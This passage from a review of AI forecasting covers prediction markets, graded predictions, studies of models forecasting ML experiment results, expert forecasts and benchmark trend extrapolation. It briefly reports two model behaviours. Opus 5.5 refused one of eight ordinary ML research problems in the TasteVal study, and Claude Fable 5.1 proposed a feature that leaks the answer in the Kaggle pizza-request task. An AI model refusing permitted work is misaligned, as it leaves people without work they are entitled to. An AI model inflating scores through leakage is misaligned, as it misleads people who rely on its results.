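These figures cover every subject, and neither study gives a rate for AI. The criminal cases have not been about AI either. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, which came in April 2026 and concerned a military operation in Venezuela. In May, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, Fortune (2026) reports. The engineer bet on what people were searching for on Google, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). In September,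 the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Inside information can make a market's price more accurate, and Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders for that reason, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But accuracy that comes from leaks is not evidence that outsiders can forecast AI releases. The benefit may also come late. If a market is open for 60 days and insiders start buying 40 hours before the launch, their bets improve the price for less than 3% of that time, and someone who checked the price a month earlier gets no benefit. On Manifold, forecasting skill was higher on OpenAI questions than on AI questions in general. Leaks could have contributed, but OpenAI also gets more news coverage than most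 AI companies, and its questions may have been easier.

### The State of AI Report's predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, is a much older record of AI predictions. Each issue since 2018 has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, without prices or probabilities. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and gives reasons. A partial hit was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an investment or the company that made it.

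| Year of prediction | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The last year looks much worse, but it had only ten predictions. If they were independent and each had the earlier hit rate of 53%, two or fewer would come true about 4% of the time. Half of the 2025 predictions were partial hits, and counting each of those as half a hit makes the decline much smaller. One partial hit was the prediction that opposition to data centres would spread across the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* says the opposition did become a campaign issue, but graded the prediction before the November vote.

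The 16 predictions about research scored 63% with half credit, and the four about investment scored 38%. One more hit instead of a miss would have raised the investment score to 63% as well. One successful prediction, from 2020, was that attention-based networks, the design behind language models, would achieve record results in computer vision. Another, from 2024, was that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so within three months.

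The State of AI Report attributes its misses mostly to timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It graded this as a miss a year later, but the prediction came true afterwards.

People who grade their own predictions can be too generous. The forecasters predicted that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI alignment organisations" within a year, and they list this as a success because Anthropic raised $450 million. Anthropic does alignment research, but it also sells AI models, so a stricter judge might not have counted it as a dedicated alignment organisation.

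An independent judge could fix the grading, but the hit rate still would not measure calibration, which requires stated probabilities. Suppose the authors had attached the same probability to all 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. With 31 hits, and partial hits counted as misses, their record would depend entirely on that probability:

| Probability given to every prediction | Brier score | Calibration |
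|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | Far too cautious |
| 50% | 0.25 | About right |
| 90% | 0.39 | Far too confident |

If they had instead given 90% to the predictions that came true and 10% to the others, their Brier score would have been 0.01. The hit rate would be 53% in every case.

The hit rate also doesn't show how much skill the predictions took, since anyone can reach 100% by predicting only what is nearly certain. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions were about unlikely events. If well-informed outsiders would have given each prediction a 20% chance, about 12 of the 59 should have come true, and 31 would be an outstanding result. If they would have given each a 60% chance, about 35 should have come true, and 31 would be slightly disappointing. A market on each prediction, opened the day the report came out, would have recorded how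 likely outsiders thought it was.

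## Predicting the results of machine learning experiments

Forecasting the result of an experiment is a purer test of technical judgment than forecasting release dates or rankings, which depend partly on companies' decisions. Researchers predict results whenever they choose which idea to work on next, but they rarely write their predictions down. Since 2025, several groups have collected forecasts of experimental results from researchers and language models and compared them with the actual results.

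### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen and colleagues had people and language models pick the better of two methods from published conference papers. To build the pairs, a language model read each paper's tables, recorded which method won on each benchmark, and summarised the methods without mentioning any results. Papers often describe older methods briefly or unfavourably, so the summary of an older method came from the paper that introduced it. The researchers only paired methods that the same paper had compared, since results from different papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the methods.

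A model trained on the paper could reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. The base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had training data up to 1 June 2024, so every test pair included at least one idea published after that date. The search tool that supplied background reading returned only earlier papers. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

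A forecaster might also do well by picking the newer idea without judging either one, because papers usually report that their own new method wins. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference to its accuracy.

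| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs | 45 | 64.4% |
| The same fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, not fine-tuned | 1,585 | 51.9% |

Wen and colleagues concluded that models without fine-tuning do no better than random guessing, but their scoring method makes this conclusion too harsh. They showed each model every pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed randomly each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers on 20% of the pairs, for example, it would have been right in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so its average accuracy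 on a single showing would have been about 62%, 10 percentage points above its score.

The experts gave only one answer per pair, so they did not face this penalty. The comparison may therefore understate the fine-tuned system's lead over them.

#### How much the expert result can support

The 45 pairs covered five topics in language processing, including reasoning and AI agents. Five researchers judged the pairs on each topic, and 68% of them had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and received $50 for completing their set, whether or not they were right.

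The system answered 29 of the 45 pairs correctly (64.4%) and the experts' majority vote answered 22 correctly (48.9%), a difference of only seven answers. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts, so the experts may have been somewhat better than chance. The system also did worse on these pairs than on the full test set, by more than luck would easily explain, so these pairs were probably harder than average. Nobody knows how the experts would have done on the other 1,540.

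The 60.0% for the best expert on each topic is not evidence of skill, because luck alone would typically produce a higher figure. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people flip coins on nine questions, the best of them will get 69% right on average. Wen and colleagues intended the 60.0% as a generous upper limit for the experts.

The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. On average, 75.1% of their answers matched the majority on the same pair. If five experts had answered by flipping coins, the average would have been 69%.

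The low agreement helps show how accurate the individual experts were. If each expert had been right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the majority would have been right about 68% of the time, and a score as low as 22 out of 45 would have been very unlikely. If each had been right 55% of the time, the majority would have been right 59% of the time, which is consistent with that score. The individual experts therefore probably performed at or near chance on these pairs.

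Experts can also fail at this kind of task while agreeing strongly. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes an example from outside machine learning, in which 15 experts predicted the winners of website tests that compare two versions of a page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote got 24 of 50 tests right. Their answers were so similar that the 15 experts were worth fewer than two independent ones:

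effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

Here n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Adding more experts of the same kind would have made almost no difference.

#### Ideas that nobody had published

Conference papers are a selected sample, because researchers seldom publish methods that fail. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. About half of the ideas came from an AI system and half from human experts. Excluding ties left 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method.

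The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill on its own. However, it is consistent with the score on published ideas, and the system could not have had access to the results it was predicting.

The stress tests also found some dependence on superficial features. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features the system might rely on, such as heavier mathematics or a narrower application, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and on 68.5% of pairs where it did not. The features may have some real predictive value, so part of this gap could be legitimate. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* extends the approach to 11,488 pairs from 724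 benchmark leaderboards and to much smaller models, with similar checks on wording, length and order.

### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five recent models to predict the score a change would produce, rather than just pick the better idea.

The researchers used eight tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model. For each task, they gave an AI model a working solution and asked for ideas to change it. Half of the requests were for changes that would improve the score, and half were for plausible changes that would worsen it. The model implemented each of its ideas, and the researchers measured the new score. They then repeated the process from the changed solutions. Three models each proposed 12 ideas per task,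 or 288 in total, and 269 of these were usable.

The forecasting models received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code. Because the tasks are scored on different scales, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation (σ) of all the score changes on that task. A change of +1σ is an improvement of about typical size for the task.

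One of the tasks is to predict which requests for free pizza on an online forum succeed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column with the name of the person who gave the pizza, where known. Only successful requests have a giver, so the column nearly reveals the answer. Adding it raised the score by 2.75σ. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, predicted a fall of 0.54σ.

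Opus 5.5 did much worse on a dog breed identification task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proposed a change meant to lower the score, a stronger penalty on large weights in the classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Average actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
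| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain. It is 1 if the predictions and results lie on a straight line, and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column follows from R² and the slope, as explained below.

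Judging from the success rates that Bansal and colleagues report for each model's proposals, about 43% of the ideas improved the score. A forecaster who always predicted a decline would have been right up to 57% of the time, so 57% is a better baseline than 50% for accuracy on direction. All five models beat it. Many of the changes were tiny, and their direction may have depended on chance. Every model was more accurate when the researchers excluded changes smaller than 0.25σ.

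#### What the slope means

The slope measures how much the predictions grow as the actual changes get larger. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.61, so when an idea improved the score by 2σ, the model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ. The slope was below 1 for every model, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all of them systematically underestimate large changes.

This is true of the ideas that turned out to have large effects, but it would also be true of an ideal forecaster with incomplete information. Some large changes are partly luck, which nobody can predict. Suppose a forecaster always states the average result that the available information supports. The slope of that forecaster's predictions against the results is then

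slope = variance of the predictions / variance of the results = R²

A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49 rather than 1. Opus 5.5's slope is higher, so its predictions were somewhat too extreme for the information they contained.

Someone who uses the predictions needs to know the reverse relationship, which is how large the actual change is on average when a model predicts a given change. Its slope is R² divided by the original slope:

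0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2σ, the average improvement was thus about 1.6σ. A researcher who scaled up the model's predictions after reading that it underestimates large changes would make them less accurate. By this calculation, all five models' predictions were too extreme, by a fifth to two-fifths.

The same effect applies to people's forecasts. Anyone who picks out the largest jump in a benchmark record after the fact will usually find that forecasters underestimated it, even if the forecasts were well calibrated overall.

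#### Usefulness and limits

An R² of 0.49 can be more useful than it sounds. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks highest will, on average, improve on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. A laboratory with a hundred ideas and enough computing power to test only a few would benefit considerably from such a ranking.

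Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on identifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. Each task had at most 36 ideas, and one or two very large changes can strongly affect the R², so some of this variation is probably noise.

The three strongest models predicted results more accurately when they reasoned more before answering. The R² for Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. The models did not measurably favour their own ideas. Which model wrote the code also made little difference. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them.

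Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how high an R² a perfect forecaster could have reached. The runs had a 15-minute limit, which makes them very different from training a large language model. The competitions are also old and have published solutions, so the models may have known which techniques worked.

A forecaster may have no such experience with a new problem. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of past experiments from three projects that train language models and asked them to choose among changes to a fourth, Qwen3. The records reduced the models' selection regret (how far the chosen change falls short of the best one available) by 78%. In tests with 13 models, adding research knowledge sometimes improved the rankings more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. If the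 same is true of people, the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues might have done better with an hour of reading than they did with nine minutes per pair.

Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the models with people. The nearest recent comparison, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), is indirect. It had 20 AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight machine learning problems. One fixed AI system wrote all the code, so the participants' programming skill did not matter. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field beforehand.

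Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). It refused to work on one of the eight problems. Fable 5.1 had a ratio of about 1.7, but the interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts.

Choosing good experiments requires some sense of what will work, so this result suggests that the best models of late 2026 can match human experts at judging what will work. However, the participants also learned from each result before choosing the next experiment, so a person or model could do well by interpreting results skilfully even if their initial predictions were poor.

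### People against GPT-4o on research advances

People did much better in a study that asked about whole research advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 published advances from eight fields into forecasting questions. For 100 advances in AI, they gave the same background information to human participants and to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023.

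| Type of question | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Which technical approach will achieve it? | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| When will it become public? (score from 0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The date score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months. An error of 4.3 months on every prediction would give the human score, and an error of 6.2 months would give GPT-4o's.

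The gap of about 20 points on the yes-or-no questions is unlikely to be due to chance. But the participants answered after the events had taken place. Although Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, a person who had never seen a particular paper might still have known which methods had since become popular. GPT-4o's training data did not include this information, so the comparison probably favours people.

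GPT-4o is also an old model. On questions from all eight fields, the newer GPT-5.4 identified the right technical approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for GPT-4o. People scored 67.0%, but they answered only questions about AI. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 showed no improvement, scoring 49.1% compared with GPT-4o's 51.9%.

A weakness in the yes-or-no questions may explain part of this. The correct answer is yes if the question describes the advance as published, and no if it changes a detail. Questions with a changed detail make up 57% of the total, so always answering no would be right that often. But a changed claim may still be true even if the paper does not support it, so a forecaster who judges it plausible is not necessarily wrong about the future.

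All the models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors between 4 and 26 months. Part of this error arises because Wu and colleagues included only advances published by March 2026, so a forecaster who spread the dates sensibly over several years would look too late on average. Dillon's early count of Metaculus date questions had the same selection bias.

One question in the study avoids this problem because Wu and colleagues wrote it before the outcome was known. In April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the computer-use benchmark, was 79.6%. The researchers asked the models when the record would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is a single outcome, but it resembles the many cases in which benchmark records rose faster than people expected.

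### Expert forecasts of what AI would measure up to

Experts have also forecast the results of studies that measured AI systems directly. They overestimated how much AI would help people in two randomised trials and underestimated how soon it would match specialists on a written test.

#### Developer speed

METR ran the earlier of the two trials between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues also gave economists and machine learning experts detailed information about the design and the projects, then asked them to forecast the result (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

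| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists (mean) | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts (mean) | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the machine learning experts expected 62 minutes with it on average, but the measured effect corresponds to 119 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the change in completion time ran from +2% to +39%, so even its lower end was far from the average forecasts. The machine learning experts' predictions ranged from an 89% reduction to no change, with a median reduction of 33%. The economists' median was a 37.5% reduction, but at least one of them expected an 82% increase.

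The experts could earn more by being accurate. Most of them had the chance to receive up to $50, according to the formula

payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast ratio)²), but never less than zero

The ratio is the time without AI divided by the time with it. The median machine learning expert forecast a 33% reduction in time, which is a ratio of 1.5. The true ratio was 0.84, so that expert would have earned about $28, while someone who forecast no effect would have earned about $49. Becker and colleagues note that the minimum payment of zero makes the payment rule improper.

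The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks were somewhat informative. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most, and the slowdown was largest where they had expected the least help.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) estimated that task completion time changed by −18% for ten programmers from the original trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for 47 new participants (interval −15% to +9%). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The expert forecasts concerned the tools of early 2025, so the later estimates do not make them more accurate.

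#### Laboratory work by novices

In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helped 153 novices to complete three basic tasks in a biology laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

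| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Only about five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, whereas in the 2022 tournament domain experts predicted AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters. The groups of forecasters were small, but their order stayed the same in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the forecasts.

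#### The virology test

An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a comparison, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, between OpenAI's o3 and the best of five teams of virologists who took the test. o3 had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. TIME reported that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, compared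 with 43.8% for o3.

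## Trend lines and statistical models as forecasters

Anyone can extend a trend line, so a forecaster is only worth consulting if their predictions are more accurate than that line. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. Researchers have since published benchmark score forecasts based on more careful formulas, and the target dates for several of them have passed.

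### How to extrapolate a benchmark score

A straight line through rising benchmark scores eventually predicts more than 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off near a ceiling:

score = c / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here c is the ceiling and x is the quantity that predicts the score, such as the date. The forecaster picks a and b so that the curve fits the known scores as closely as possible. The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the score divided by the difference between the ceiling and the score. On an S-curve, the odds grow by the same factor for every unit of x.

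Suppose the record on a benchmark was 20% in January 2024 and 50% in January 2025, and the ceiling is 100%. The odds (the score divided by its distance from the ceiling) rose from 20/80 = 0.25 to 50/50 = 1, so they quadrupled in a year. If they quadruple again, they will reach 4 in January 2026, which is a score of 80%. If a tenth of the problems are faulty and the real ceiling is 90%, the odds rose from 20/70 to 50/40, a factor of 4.4, and the forecast is 76%.

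| Assumption | January 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | 110% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 80% | 94% |
| S-curve, ceiling 90% | 76% | 86% |
| S-curve, ceiling 70% | 66% | 69% |

The ceiling is almost impossible to estimate from early scores. If the two scores had been 5% and 10%, ceilings of 100% and 50% would give similar forecasts for the next year (19% and 18%) but very different ones for five years ahead (82% and 47%). METR gives this difficulty as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to the growth of its time horizon.

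Forecasters mostly choose one of three quantities for x. The first is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, but companies no longer publish it for most leading models. The second is release date, which is public and reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability across 757 models. The third is a general capability index, which combines results from many tests.

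Forecasting a benchmark score from an index usually takes two steps. To continue the example, suppose the best model's rating on some index rose from 1,200 to 1,300 during 2024. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a rating of 1,400 in January 2026, and an S-curve relating ratings to benchmark scores converts 1,400 into 80%. This method can draw on more data, because the S-curve can use every model with a rating and a score, whereas a curve of records over time can use only the few record-holders.

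The S shape is an assumption, though it has held up on at least one test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares it with a more flexible curve for the best scores at each level of training compute on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. The two curves were much the same.

### Early tests: GPT-4 and BIG-Bench

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind about its own model. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models that had used no more than a thousandth of the compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the researchers relied on a power law:

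average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are constants estimated from the small models. Suppose the average is 1.6 for a model trained with a thousandth of the compute, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 20%. If each tenfold increase in compute reduces the average by a third, three such increases bring it to 0.47, a typical pass rate of about 62%.

To forecast GPT-4's performance, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It described its forecast for one group as very accurate and the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Conditions were favourable because OpenAI knew the exact compute, could train small models in the same way as GPT-4, and left out problems that the small models almost never solved. It also registered the forecast privately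 and chose which group's results to show in a chart.

David Owen of Epoch AI tested how accurately outsiders could forecast benchmark scores using models from different companies. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), he fitted curves to the scores of eleven families of models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks.

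Combining tasks reduces forecast error because some of the errors cancel out. If errors of 18 points on individual tasks were independent, the combined score across 23 tasks would typically be off by about 4 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that models tended to beat the curve, or fall short of it, on many tasks at once. By one estimate, the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every nine months, so a tenfold increase took about two and a half years. An error of 6 points is respectable over that period, but most questions that people forecast are about a single benchmark.

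### Forecasts of agent benchmarks for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. They used 38 models and six tests, including GPQA and the hardest MATH problems. They fitted each method to the older models and checked it on the next group of newer ones, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. These are the typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error):

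| Starting from | Directly to the score | By way of Chatbot Arena ratings | By way of a combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The combined benchmark score, which is the weighted sum of test results that best captures the differences between models, gave the smallest error. Pimpale and colleagues instead used Chatbot Arena ratings for their actual forecasts because nearly every leading model has a rating. The ranking of methods is uncertain because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months.

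In February 2025, they used this method to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks about eleven months ahead. For two of the benchmarks, they made separate forecasts for a simple agent of their own and for the best published agents. The two kinds of agent can score very differently with the same model. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best published agent solved 62.2%.

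| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Record at the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 | −0.40 |

The error column compares the record with the best-agent forecast where there is one. For SWE-bench Verified, the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88% was almost the same as the curve's. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% for this benchmark. If 5% to 10% of its problems contain mistakes, as Epoch AI reports, a lower ceiling would have reduced the overshoot.

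The two underestimates probably have a common cause. Developers had put little effort into building good agents for Cybench, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models on RE-Bench. The curves were extrapolated from scores lower than the models could have achieved, so they missed the gains that came with more effort. Pimpale and colleagues warned about this for RE-Bench. They expected a score of 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed 1 about a year before the central date, which was within the interval, but the interval was wide enough to include almost any result.

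### METR's doubling time

METR's trend line is another form of forecast. In March 2025, METR reported that AI models' time horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling time nearer four months, but that estimate rested on few models.

The next table extends both trends from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and had a METR time horizon of about one hour. The measurements for the two Opus models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and from Planned Obsolescence. The last measurement comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that update from a report in The Information.

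| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 19 | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | about one work week |

The seven-month trend was based on six years of data, but its forecasts were too low by a factor of two within nine months and by a factor of about six after 19 months (taking a work week as 40 hours). For both Opus models, its forecast was below METR's entire confidence interval. The four-month trend was much closer but still somewhat too slow. By November 2026, the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

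It is easier to pick the right trend in hindsight. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR later estimated 109 days for the whole period since 2024 on its old tasks, but that figure includes models from late 2025, which nobody forecasting in spring 2025 could have used.

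*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the length of tasks from how well AI systems do on them, without timing people on each one. It finds that the length of task leading models complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every six months, so METR's faster rate may depend partly on its choice of tasks.

### The grading of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, combined trend lines with its authors' judgement about when AI would begin to speed up AI research. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

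| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2025 (as first drawn) | 4 hours | at most about 1.5 hours |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 4-hour figure comes from a commenter's reading of the scenario's graph in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In August 2025, when METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5, the commenter correctly doubted that any model would reach 4 hours by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project later found an error in the graph. Progress was much slower than the published curve, at 0.66 times its pace, but close to a typical curve from the model that was supposed to have produced the graph, at 1.04 times its pace.

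To combine measures with different units, the graders estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level in eight months and real progress takes twelve, the pace is 67%. The overall pace was about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The graders preferred the lower figure because they did not want one subject to make up nearly half of the total.

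By October 2026, Todd was citing a pace of 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that one central part of the scenario was ahead of schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If so, AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month lead is very uncertain.

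Naam compares the scenario with companies' own work instead of benchmark tasks and reaches the opposite conclusion. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google measured internally. The scenario is also hard to grade as a forecast, because it describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later.

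### Where the curves fail

A curve fitted to past results contains no information about methods that nobody has used yet. Pimpale and colleagues fitted theirs almost entirely to models that had improved through larger training runs, and warned that their forecasts might be too low because of reasoning models such as o1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, shows how suddenly reasoning models took the lead. Every model that set a new high on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The Minerva result on MATH in 2022 was a similarly sudden change.

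#### Saturation

When benchmark scores are close to the maximum, trend-line forecasts become accurate but uninformative. If the best score is 97%, a trend line will correctly predict about 98% for next year whether AI improves a little or a lot.

METR's measure has no such limit in principle, but its set of tasks does. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. Once models passed 16 hours, the most METR could measure reliably, it had to add longer tasks to check whether the trend continued.

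#### Changed tests

Adding tasks can also change the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the time horizon grows 4.6-fold at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second, so a forecaster's answer would have risen by about half without any new model.

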